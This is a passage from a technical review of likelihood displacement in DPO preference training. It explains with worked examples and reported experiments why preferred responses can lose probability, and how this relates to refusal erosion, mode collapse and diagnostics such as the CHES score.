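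The definition compares a response's likelihood at the end of training with its likelihood at the start. A response that becomes much more likely and then loses half of that gain isn't displaced, even though a graph of the run would show a long decline. Some of the evidence below shows this kind of decline.

The loss allows displacement because it depends only on the margin. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and dispreferred responses a probability of 0.30 each, which leaves 0.40 for everything else. Training could produce either of these policies:

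| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Dispreferred response | 0.30 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| All other responses | 0.40 | 0.394 | 0.899 |
| Log-ratio of preferred response (nats) | 0 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| Log-ratio of dispreferred response (nats) | 0 | −3.9 | −5.7 |
| Margin (nats) | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Both policies make the preferred response 100 times as likely as the dispreferred one, so both have a margin of $\ln 100$. They therefore have the same loss and the same sigmoid weight at any beta (at a beta of 0.1, the loss is 0.489). But only policy B displaces the preferred response. If the other responses keep their relative proportions, policy A's KL divergence from the reference is 0.39 nats and policy B's is 0.61, so an explicit KL penalty would favour policy A.

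In this example, the preferred response's log-probability can rise by at most 1.2 nats, because its probability can't exceed 1. Any wider margin requires the dispreferred response to become less likely, and the loss doesn't prevent that response's probability from falling further than necessary.

### Reports from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Pal and colleagues published *Smaug*, which proposed a modified DPO loss to keep preferred responses likely. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* suggested that the fall in likelihood comes from pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one response into the other. For example, a worked solution might be paired with a copy that has one wrong digit. Both responses share all the text before that digit, so the log probability of that text cancels out of the margin, and the loss doesn't change if the text becomes less likely.

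Pang and colleagues and Tajwar and colleagues observed the same fall in other work from 2024. Tajwar and colleagues found that it got worse with more training pairs, and they attributed it partly to limited model capacity. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the teams behind Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron added a supervised term to their loss to preserve formatting and keep the log probability of preferred responses from dropping.

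Preferred responses that the model has never trained on can also become less likely. Yang and colleagues compared a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3-8B with the same model after DPO, using test pairs from UltraFeedback. Most preferred and dispreferred responses had a high log probability before DPO, but far fewer did afterward. Some responses became more likely, but the mean log probability fell for both kinds.

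Yang and colleagues think the fall in likelihood on test data could harm generalisation. However, the responses in UltraFeedback come from many different language models. A model that has learned to write better answers in its own style could also assign those responses a lower likelihood, so the fall alone doesn't show that the model got worse.

They also give examples of UltraFeedback pairs with very similar responses. In one pair, the preferred response adds little more than the words "the protagonist" to the dispreferred one. In another, both responses are the single word "Female." Identical responses can't cause displacement, because their margin is always zero and the two gradient terms cancel. Nearly identical pairs are more of a concern, since DPO trains the model to widen the margin between texts that mean the same thing.

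In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained InternVL3-14B, a model that takes both images and text, on about 320,000 preference pairs with a beta of 0.1. Under DPO, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose early in training, then declined markedly after about step 1,000 and ended near +2. The implicit reward of dispreferred responses fell to about −25.

They describe this as likelihood displacement, but it doesn't meet the definition above. The curve falls from a peak, but at a beta of 0.1, an implicit reward of +2 is a log-ratio of +20 nats, so the preferred responses were still far more likely than under the reference policy.

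Huang and colleagues argue that the decline makes the model rely on common language patterns instead of the image, and so describe things that aren't there. On POPE, a benchmark for hallucinated objects, DPO lowered the score from 88.5 to 86.9. But it raised the score on an instruction-following test from 0.48 to 0.50, and on an English text-recognition test from 0.456 to 0.479.

The POPE result is weak evidence that the falling reward caused the hallucinations. Under IPO, the reward of preferred responses hardly moved from its starting value, yet the model scored 88.7 on POPE. A low reward for preferred responses therefore can't be enough to lower the score. DPO also pushed dispreferred responses about 250 nats below the reference, and this much larger change could have caused the hallucinations instead. The pattern differed in an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, where IPO scored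 85.6 and DPO 86.9.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* for a given pair if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it *catastrophic* if substantially worse responses gain probability, such as ones with the opposite meaning. The displacement in policy B in the table above could be either, depending on what the "other responses" are.

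The log probabilities of the training responses can't distinguish these cases. One has to judge the model's output, which is hard to do systematically for open-ended prompts. Razin and colleagues therefore chose two settings where responses are easy to sort by meaning.

### Training on a single token

Their simpler experiment used 1,000 statements from a dataset called Persona, all about whether the ends justify the means. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and the model had to answer with one token, such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Never".

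They first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B for one epoch on suitable answers. They then picked one prompt at random and trained on it alone for 100 DPO steps with a beta of 0.1. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each model and pair of tokens, and discarded any run in which the loss ever rose. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the remaining runs, along with notable tokens with a different meaning that gained probability.

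| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Gains for tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none listed |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none listed |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none listed |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

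When the two training tokens had opposite meanings, the tokens that gained notable probability were variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. Tokens with a different meaning gained probability only when the two training tokens were similar. For example, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to answer "Yes".

This experiment shows that displacement doesn't require many training pairs or long responses, since it used one pair of one-token responses. It doesn't require supervised fine-tuning either, because the preferred token also lost probability in models that had skipped that stage. Displacement also occurred with IPO, where the probability of "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B, and "Yes" had gained 0.50 on average by step 25.

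The timing makes the result less alarming than the table suggests. In all eight OLMo-1B runs where "No" was preferred to "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens with the largest gains at step 5, gaining 0.40 on average. By step 25, no form of "Yes" was in the top three. A lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 on average, so the model was giving the right answer again in a slightly different form.

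Tokens with the opposite meaning were also rarer in the other models. In Gemma-2B, "yes" was among the top three gains at step 5 in two of ten runs, and "Yeah" in one. In Llama-3-8B, "No" and "Never" each appeared in one of five runs, and neither remained by step 25.

Most of the falls in the table are also falls from a peak. In four of the six rows, the preferred token was more likely at step 100 than before DPO began. For example, "Sure" gained 0.86 on average in Llama-3-8B despite a large drop during training. In the other two rows, variants of the same word had replaced the preferred token by the end.

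The experiment therefore shows that catastrophic displacement can happen in the simplest possible setting, but not that it persists. Even brief displacement early in training could matter in practice, because developers often train for a single epoch. The model then sees each pair once rather than 100 times, so training may end before later updates to the same pair can correct the problem.

### Training models to refuse

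The second experiment used a more realistic task and had a worse result. Razin and colleagues tried to make two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and sampled two responses per request from each model. A judge model then classified each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.

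A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. When both responses were refusals or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. Razin and colleagues set aside 15% of the requests for testing and ran one epoch of DPO on the rest, about 370 pairs.

The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on the test requests. The training data contained no ordinary requests and always favoured a refusal over a non-refusal, so the drops were not the result of a trade-off between refusal and helpfulness.

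The models already refused most of the requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had refused both times in nearly the same words, and the reward model had rated one refusal higher, but after training, Llama wrote the email.

The log probability of preferred responses fell by 48 nats on average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 59 for Gemma-2B-IT. A fall of 48 nats makes a response about 10²¹ times less likely. Both falls meet the definition of displacement because they are measured from before training to after it, unlike many of the falls in the single-token runs. The fall varied a lot between the three Llama runs, with a standard deviation of 22 nats.

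Training on more distinct pairs avoided the problem. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with responses that human raters had labelled, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The log-probability of preferred responses then rose by 25 nats for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 55 for Gemma-2B-IT, and refusal rates didn't drop. The comparison is imperfect because these responses came from other models and the learning rate was five times lower.

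Two other results complicate the explanation that refusals declined because the preferred responses lost probability. When Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the most dissimilar responses, refusal rates rose. Yet the log probability of preferred responses still fell, by 28 nats for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 46 for Gemma-2B-IT. Evidently a model can refuse more often even when particular refusals become much less likely, so the size of the fall is a poor indicator of the harm.

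Razin and colleagues also trained models separately on pairs of refusals and pairs of non-refusals, and refusal rates dropped in both cases. If displacement only moved probability from one type of response to the other, training on pairs of non-refusals should have made refusals more common. The probability may have gone to other ways of complying, or the training may have weakened the models' general tendency to refuse. The researchers had tried five learning rates and chosen the highest that still lowered the loss by the end of training, so the updates may have been unusually large.

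Despite these complications, the result is the best evidence that displacement can come with serious harm. Developers often apply preference training to a model that already behaves fairly well, and they commonly sample both responses from that model, so both are often acceptable. The experiment doesn't show how likely the same failure is when refusal data form a small part of a large and varied dataset.

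### Displacement while answers improve

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, and infer that displacement may often be benign in that setting. In experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan, for example, length-controlled win rates more than doubled. But a successful model could have been better without displacement, so success alone is limited evidence that displacement is benign. More direct evidence requires measuring likelihood and quality during the same training run.

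Shi and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, for one epoch on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each method. Every 50 steps, they recorded the mean log probability per token of preferred responses in a held-out set.

To measure quality, they had each model answer 433 prompts, including coding, reasoning and closed questions. A reward model scored each answer and a competing answer, usually from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The sigmoid of the difference between the two scores gave the probability of a win.

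In the DPO and IPO runs on UltraFeedback, the model at first improved, as measured by win probability, even as preferred responses became less likely. The win probability later fell. With some settings, it fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch, as the gap between preferred and dispreferred responses became very large.

The highest win probabilities therefore came at intermediate likelihoods, not where preferred responses were most likely and dispreferred ones least likely. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line and a parabola to win probability as a function of likelihood. The parabola's typical error was 24% lower than the line's for the smaller model and 26% lower for the larger one. A parabola has one more parameter than a line, so it always fits at least as well, but an unnecessary parameter would rarely reduce the error this much.

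These results count against treating a high likelihood of preferred responses as a goal in itself. They don't show that this likelihood determines quality, because it changes along with the margin, the number of steps and the distance from the reference policy. Quality was also measured by a reward model's score. Shi and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that likelihood is related to the length of the model's answers, and found no significant correlation for either model.

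Shi and colleagues' explanation is that lower likelihood makes outputs more diverse, and that moderate diversity helps the model generalise. Within each method, models that assigned lower likelihood to preferred responses used more varied wording across prompts, so displacement and mode collapse did not increase together in these runs. But the diversity measure, distinct n-grams, can't distinguish good variety from gibberish. In the DPO and IPO runs, it kept rising after the win probability had begun to fall, and Shi and colleagues think the model had started to produce irrelevant or nonsensical tokens.

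One proposed warning sign is the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens. To simplify, suppose there are only two tokens, and the one from the preferred response starts with a probability of 0.8 and the alternative with 0.2. The entropy is then 0.72 bits. As training moves probability to the alternative, entropy rises to 1 bit when the two are equally likely, then falls back to 0.72 bits when the preferred token's probability reaches 0.2. A rise followed by a fall therefore suggests that other tokens have become more likely than the preferred ones.

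In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy and win probability often began to fall at the same point. In the hinge-loss runs, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens together lost probability, so the model was more likely to sample something outside the top ten. One possible result is text that switches between languages. The entropy signal is useful because the training loss can keep improving throughout these changes, though Shi and colleagues tested the signal only on models from one developer.

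### Tasks with few correct answers

A preferred response can become less likely without harm only if other good responses can take up the lost probability. A request for a birthday message has many good answers, so making one of them less likely may do no harm. But at many points in a mathematical solution, only one number is correct, and if it becomes less likely, most of the lost probability has to go to wrong numbers.

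The same drop in a correct solution's log probability can affect accuracy very differently depending on which tokens become less likely. Suppose a correct solution of 200 tokens loses 20 nats of log probability. If the loss comes entirely from wording, for example because the model now writes "so" instead of "therefore", the model's accuracy needn't change. But if the solution contains ten numbers, each with a probability of 0.9, and each loses 2 nats, the probability of each number falls to 0.12, and the chance of getting all ten right drops from 35% to less than one in a billion.

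Displacement may therefore do more harm in mathematics than in open-ended chat, even when the measured likelihood falls by the same amount. The two responses in a mathematics preference pair can also be very similar, since a correct solution and an incorrect one may share most of their steps. But developers can check final answers automatically, which makes harmful displacement easier to notice than in chat.

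Shi and colleagues provide indirect support from factual questions, which also have few correct answers. They tested their models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and 7,993 from TriviaQA, scoring each answer by its word overlap with the correct one. Models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better, and unlike win probabilities, the scores did not decline at high likelihoods. Exact word matching can penalise a correct answer for being in a different style, so they repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge and found a similar trend.

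This is a correlation, and the models with a lower likelihood may have moved further from their starting point and forgotten more. Recalling a fact is also different from carrying out a calculation. UltraFeedback consists of general instructions, so the measured likelihood was that of ordinary responses, not of answers to the test questions.

The refusal experiment shows that the number of acceptable answers can't be the only factor. There are thousands of ways to turn down a request for a fraudulent email, so when training made two of them less likely, the probability could have moved to any of the others. Instead, both models began to comply with many of the requests. Good alternatives make benign displacement possible, but where the probability goes depends on how an update to one response changes the probabilities of others.

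## Why the likelihood of preferred responses falls

The DPO loss allows preferred responses to become less likely but doesn't require it, so researchers have proposed at least six further explanations for the fall. Some concern the policy that training starts with or the policy it might end with, while others examine how a single gradient step changes the likelihood of each response. Most are compatible because they describe different parts of the same update.

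### Starting from a model fine-tuned on the preferred responses

Developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses before DPO, as Rafailov and colleagues did for their dialogue experiment. Their later paper, *From r to Q* (2024), attributes the fall in likelihood to this stage. Fine-tuning raises the mean log probability of those responses as far as it can, so any later change in that mean can only be a decrease.

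Let $p_w$ be the distribution that the preferred responses come from. If fine-tuning has made the reference policy equal to $p_w$, the average log-ratio of preferred responses is minus a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \;\le\; 0$$

Suppose the preferred response to a prompt is A half the time and B the other half, and the fine-tuned model gives each a probability of 0.5. If DPO changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, A's log-probability rises by 0.47 nats and B's falls by 0.92, so the average log-probability of the preferred response falls by 0.22 nats.

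The equation holds only if the reference policy matches $p_w$ exactly. In general, the average log-ratio equals $\mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The second divergence can't be negative, so the average can't exceed the first, which measures how far the reference policy is from the source of the preferred responses. The average can rise a lot if those responses come from another model and the reference policy has never trained on them.

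New preferred responses can gain little likelihood on average if the model generates its own training pairs. If both responses are independent samples from the reference policy and the better one always wins, the first divergence is $\log 2 - \tfrac12$, or about 0.19 nats. New preferred responses from the same source can't gain more than that on average, whatever the training method, but they can lose any amount. Responses in the training set can gain more if the model memorises them. The asymmetry between limited gains and unlimited losses fits the refusal experiments of Razin and colleagues, where preferred responses became less likely when the model had generated them and more likely when they came from other models.

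The argument shows the direction of the change, but not its size or which responses become more likely. Prior fine-tuning isn't a necessary cause, since Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models trained without it.

### How an update to one response changes the other

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* starts from the gradient step itself. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times beta times the sigmoid weight. For a small step, the log probabilities then change by

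$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much the two gradients point the same way. If it is zero, the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. If it is large, lowering the likelihood of the dispreferred response also pulls down that of the preferred one. The paper calls this coupling *gradient entanglement*. The difference between the two changes is $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin never shrinks.

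| Condition on the inner product | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above $\|g_w\|^2$, below $\|g_l\|^2$ | falls | falls further |
| Above $\|g_l\|^2$, below $\|g_w\|^2$ | rises further | rises |

For example, suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 1.5, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 1.2, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes by $-0.2C$ and that of the dispreferred response by $-1.05C$. If the cosine were 0.5, the log-probability of the preferred response would rise by $0.25C$. Both responses can become less likely only if the dispreferred gradient is longer than the preferred one. The paper reports that it often is.

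Supervised fine-tuning is one likely reason for this difference in length. The gradient of a token's log probability with respect to the model's output scores shrinks as the token's probability approaches 1. Its length is at most 0.014 at a probability of 0.99 and at least 0.9 at a probability of 0.1. Training on the preferred responses gives their tokens high probabilities, so their gradients tend to be short. DPO then makes the dispreferred tokens less likely, which lengthens their gradients further.

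The sigmoid weight appears only in $C$, so for a single pair it changes the size of the step but not which row of the table applies. If the preferred response's likelihood is falling, a smaller weight slows the fall but does not reverse it.

To explain why the inner product might be large, the paper analyses two responses that differ in one token and then continue identically. The model's predictions for the text before that token do not change. The preferred token becomes more likely, but every later token in the preferred response loses log probability. The proof assumes that each of these later tokens is at least as likely after the preferred token as after the dispreferred one.

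Small losses on shared tokens can add up to more than the gain where the responses differ. Suppose the two differing tokens are equally likely, and each later position has only two possible tokens. If the shared token has probability 0.9 in the preferred response and 0.7 in the dispreferred one, each later position loses 0.04 in log-probability for every 1 gained at the point of difference. A shared ending of more than 25 tokens then makes the whole preferred response less likely, even though the model has become more likely to choose the preferred token at the point of difference.

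In the paper's experiments, GPT-2 small behaved as this analysis predicts when trained with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets, using answers of different lengths. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. When both answers continued with "sentiment", the preferred one became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the two answers' gradients was negative for single words, positive for longer answers, and highest for the longest. In a version where the two answers shared text, the gradients of the sentiment words opposed each other, while those of the identical words were strongly aligned.

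The paper also reports results for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B trained on Reddit summaries. DPO made both the preferred and rejected responses less likely. Losses with an extra term to raise the preferred response's likelihood did raise it, which is unsurprising. Both results agree with the condition, but the GPT-2 test is more informative because it varied the responses and kept the loss the same.

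### Similar responses and the geometry of embeddings

Razin and colleagues calculate the same inner product using the model's internal vectors. To predict the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the *hidden embedding*. It then scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with a vector $W_z$, the token's *unembedding*, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Razin and colleagues treat the hidden embedding of each text as a freely trainable parameter, so their analysis leaves out the network that produces it.

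For a single pair of one-token responses, let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the unembeddings of the preferred and dispreferred tokens and $p_z$ the current probability of token $z$. The log probability of the preferred token then changes at a rate proportional to

$$m \;-\; (1-p_+ + p_-)\,\langle W_+, W_-\rangle \;-\; \sum_{z\ne +,-} p_z\,\langle W_z,\, W_+ - W_-\rangle$$

$$m = (1-p_+)\|W_+\|^2 + p_-\|W_-\|^2 + (1-p_+ + p_-)\|h\|^2$$

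The term $m$ is never negative, so it can only raise the preferred token's likelihood. The next term lowers that likelihood when the two training tokens have similar unembeddings. The sum covers all other tokens and lowers the preferred token's likelihood when likely tokens lie in the direction $W_+ - W_-$, because each step moves the hidden embedding in that direction and raises the score of any token whose unembedding points the same way.

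Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. For example, suppose the vocabulary has only these three tokens, each with a two-dimensional unembedding whose first coordinate roughly represents negation, and the hidden embedding is (0.2, 1.4).

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Rate of change of log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (4, 2) | 0.75 | −2.1 |
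| Never (dispreferred) | (8, 0) | 0.10 | −26.1 |
| Yes | (−4, 2) | 0.15 | +27.9 |

"Never" lies further along the negation axis than "No", so the direction $W_+ - W_-$ is (−4, 2), which points away from negation and towards "Yes". In the formula, $m$ contributes 12.2, the similarity between "No" and "Never" contributes −11.3, and "Yes" contributes −3.0. The total is −2.1, so "No" becomes less likely. A step of size 0.01 raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.15 to 0.20.

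In real models, whose unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, Razin and colleagues often found that $W_+ - W_-$ had a relatively large component at right angles to $W_+$. Movement along that component doesn't change the preferred token's logit, but it can raise the logits of tokens with unrelated or opposite meanings. Their theorem gives only the rate of change at one moment, so it is consistent with their single-token runs, in which "Yes" gained probability early and later lost it to a variant of "no".

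The result depends on the hidden embedding being trainable. If it stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, the preferred token's score rises by $\|h\|^2$ per unit step, the dispreferred token's score falls by the same amount, and no other score changes, so the preferred token can't become less likely. *A Common Pitfall* proves that single-token preferred responses never become less likely under this same restriction, which is why its theorem doesn't contradict the single-token displacement that Razin and colleagues observed.

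For longer responses, the rate of change also depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Each pair of positions, one from the preferred response and one from the dispreferred, contributes a term equal to the inner product of their hidden embeddings times a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient tends to be positive when the model's prediction errors at the two positions are similar, for instance when both responses continue with the same token. Pairs of positions within the preferred response contribute similar terms with the opposite sign.

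Razin and colleagues found that most of the coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they checked. They set all of them to 1 and obtained the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle a, b\rangle - \|a\|^2$$

Here $a$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings across all positions in the preferred response, and $b$ is the same sum for the dispreferred one. The expression has the same form as the gradient condition, but with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the preferred response. Computing the score requires one pass of the data through the model and no training.

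### Testing the CHES score

To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, separately for OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They took 512 pairs from around each of five points in the ranking, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each subset with DPO. They then measured how the mean log probability of the preferred responses in each subset changed during training.

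Ranking the five subsets by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Preferred responses became much less likely in the subset with the highest scores and more likely in the one with the lowest. A random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. The pattern was similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO in place of DPO.

Razin and colleagues ran the same test with edit distance, which *Smaug* had linked to displacement, and with the similarity of the two responses' last hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted the fall in likelihood. The preferred responses became more likely in almost all of the subsets chosen by these measures, and the few falls were small.

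This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 experiment, where near-copies did cause displacement. But the GPT-2 answers differed in exactly one word and shared a fixed ending, whereas UltraFeedback responses come from many models and rarely have that structure. A small edit distance also does not show where two responses differ, and if they differ only in their last word, they have no shared ending to lose probability.

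The score depends partly on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a pair with 100 preferred and 150 dispreferred tokens would score +5,000, and swapping the lengths would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues noticed that the dispreferred response was often longer in high-scoring pairs.

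The two rival measures don't record which response is longer, so the comparison doesn't show how well length alone would have predicted displacement. Length may also cause displacement, because the gradient of a longer response sums over more tokens and so tends to be larger. Similarity of content evidently matters too. A length-normalised version of the score, which Razin and colleagues used to filter training data, tended to rank pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals above pairs with one of each.

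### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a *squeezing effect* that occurs when training lowers the probability of a response that is already unlikely. Most of the probability that moves goes to whatever was already most likely, and other responses lose probability along with the targeted one.

The effect comes from the softmax. When one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the scores lowers the log probability of token $d$, the score of every other token $j$ rises by $\eta\,p_j$ and the score of $d$ falls by $\eta(1-p_d)$. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. The table shows repeated steps with $\eta = 1$ on four tokens, where training only lowers the log probability of D.

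| Steps | A (most likely) | B (preferred) | C | D (dispreferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.000002 |

D's probability was only 0.01, so nearly all of the 0.38 that A gains comes from B and C. By the fifth step, the preferred token has lost over 90% of its probability and the distribution has collapsed onto a token that appears in no training pair. If D had started as the most likely token, the first step would instead have made all the other tokens more likely.

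This mechanism would connect displacement to mode collapse. It would be strongest for off-policy data, where the dispreferred response may be very unlikely under the model from the start. The sigmoid weight would do little to stop the mechanism, because the margin between B and D grows by 5.7 nats over the five steps, which at a beta of 0.1 would lower the weight only from 0.50 to 0.36.

But DPO also pushes B up. Raising B adds 1 to B's score and subtracts each token's probability from that token's score. Lowering D subtracts 1 from D's score and adds the same probabilities back. The probabilities cancel, so B's score rises by 1, D's falls by 1, and the scores of A and C don't change. After one step, B's probability has risen from 0.25 to 0.48 and A's has fallen from 0.60 to 0.42. Razin and colleagues use this cancellation to argue that the squeezing effect can't fully account for displacement.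 They point out that Ren and Sutherland analysed single-token responses with a fixed hidden embedding, and in that setting the preferred response never becomes less likely.

The objection is weaker for long responses because the cancellation requires both tokens to follow the same text. Once two responses diverge, the model predicts each later token of the dispreferred response from a context that does not occur in the preferred response, so no upward push offsets the squeezing there. Because the network shares parameters across contexts, the effect may spread to the preferred response and to responses outside the data. Whether it spreads strongly enough to cause displacement has to be tested experimentally.

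*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* provides the best support. In its off-policy run, probability shifted towards the model's top tokens, as expected from the squeezing effect. But that measurement doesn't show how many different responses the model would produce.

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, however, DPO models that gave preferred responses lower likelihood used more varied wording across prompts, whereas squeezing should have made their wording more uniform. Those models were also trained on off-policy responses, from UltraFeedback. Squeezing may dominate only in some runs, perhaps depending on how unlikely the dispreferred responses are before training. Researchers have not yet varied that initial likelihood while measuring both displacement and sample diversity, so the link to mode collapse remains a plausible hypothesis.

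### A penalty that covers only the responses in the data

Another explanation concerns the objective behind the loss. The RLHF objective penalises departures from the reference policy on every possible response. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, consider a weaker objective, which applies the penalty only to the set $S_x$ of responses to prompt $x$ that appear in the data:

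$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\sum_{y\in S_x}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right), \qquad f(t) = t\log t$$

If the sum covered all responses, the penalty would be the ordinary KL divergence. Pipano and colleagues prove that the objectives with either penalty lead to the same DPO loss, because their optima give the reward the same form for responses in the data, up to a constant that cancels within each pair. The derivation of DPO from RLHF therefore doesn't guarantee that the loss enforces a penalty on unseen responses.

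The weaker objective leads to displacement under one assumption, which is that some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as any response in it. Call the highest such reward $r_{\max}$. An unseen response carries no penalty, so the optimal policy shifts probability to the best unseen responses until the gain from moving any more is zero. For a response in the data, this happens when

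$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1\right) \;\le\; \frac1e$$

Every response in the data, preferred or not, ends with at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its original probability. If $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability, $t\log t$ is smallest at $t = 1/e$. When the penalty sums over only part of the distribution, it is therefore lowest if each response included has fallen to $1/e$ of its reference probability, so moderate displacement reduces the penalty. Asadi and colleagues (2025) had proved a similar result for DPO. Pipano and colleagues extend it to other choices of $f$ and propose a loss, SquaredPO, that uses a function that does not reach its minimum below $t = 1$.

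Suppose both responses in a pair have a reference probability of 0.30, beta is 0.1, and their rewards are 0.1 and 0.3 below that of the best unseen response. Their optimal probabilities are 0.041 and 0.005, and the remaining 0.95 goes to that unseen response. The margin is 2 nats, as it would be under the full KL penalty, so the loss is the same in both cases.

The assumption is mild, as Pipano and colleagues say, because a typical prompt has two responses in the data and countless others outside it. It is harder to infer from this optimum what happens in an actual training run, because DPO training has no access to the rewards of unseen responses, so nothing in the loss directs probability to the best of them.

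The lemma is better read as a proof that the loss allows displacement, even when one interprets the loss as the solution to a regularised reward problem. If the lemma were a prediction about trained models, every response in the data would have to lose at least 1 nat of log-likelihood, but preferred responses in the low-CHES subsets became more likely on average. The lemma also can't explain the size of the observed falls, or why they were larger for some pairs than for others.

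### Win rates in the data and pairs that affect each other

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that one small gradient step makes a response $y$ more likely if its true win rate is higher than the win rate the model implies, and less likely if it is lower. The true win rate, $P_{\text{true}}(y)$, is the chance that annotators prefer $y$ to the other responses it is compared with in the data. The implied win rate, $P_\theta(y)$, is the average of $\sigma$ applied to the difference in implicit rewards between $y$ and those same responses.

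At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so every response has an implied win rate of 50%. A response that annotators prefer 60% of the time becomes more likely at first, but becomes less likely if its implied win rate overshoots 60%. The same can happen with fixed labels when a response appears in several pairs. If four ranked responses to a prompt appear in every possible pair, the second-best wins two of its three comparisons. According to the theorem, it will start to become less likely once its implied win rate passes 67%.

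A response that appears in only one pair and wins it has a recorded win rate of 100%. The implied rate is always lower, so according to the theorem the response should always become more likely. Displacement in datasets with one pair per prompt therefore departs from the theorem, and the paper treats it as a departure.

In the paper's first test, a single gradient step on one pair made the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Most other responses hardly changed, though one similar in meaning to the preferred response also became more likely. When the step used a whole dataset of pairs at once, many of the preferred responses became less likely. The paper attributes this to semantic correlations, meaning that an update for one pair also affects similar responses in other pairs.

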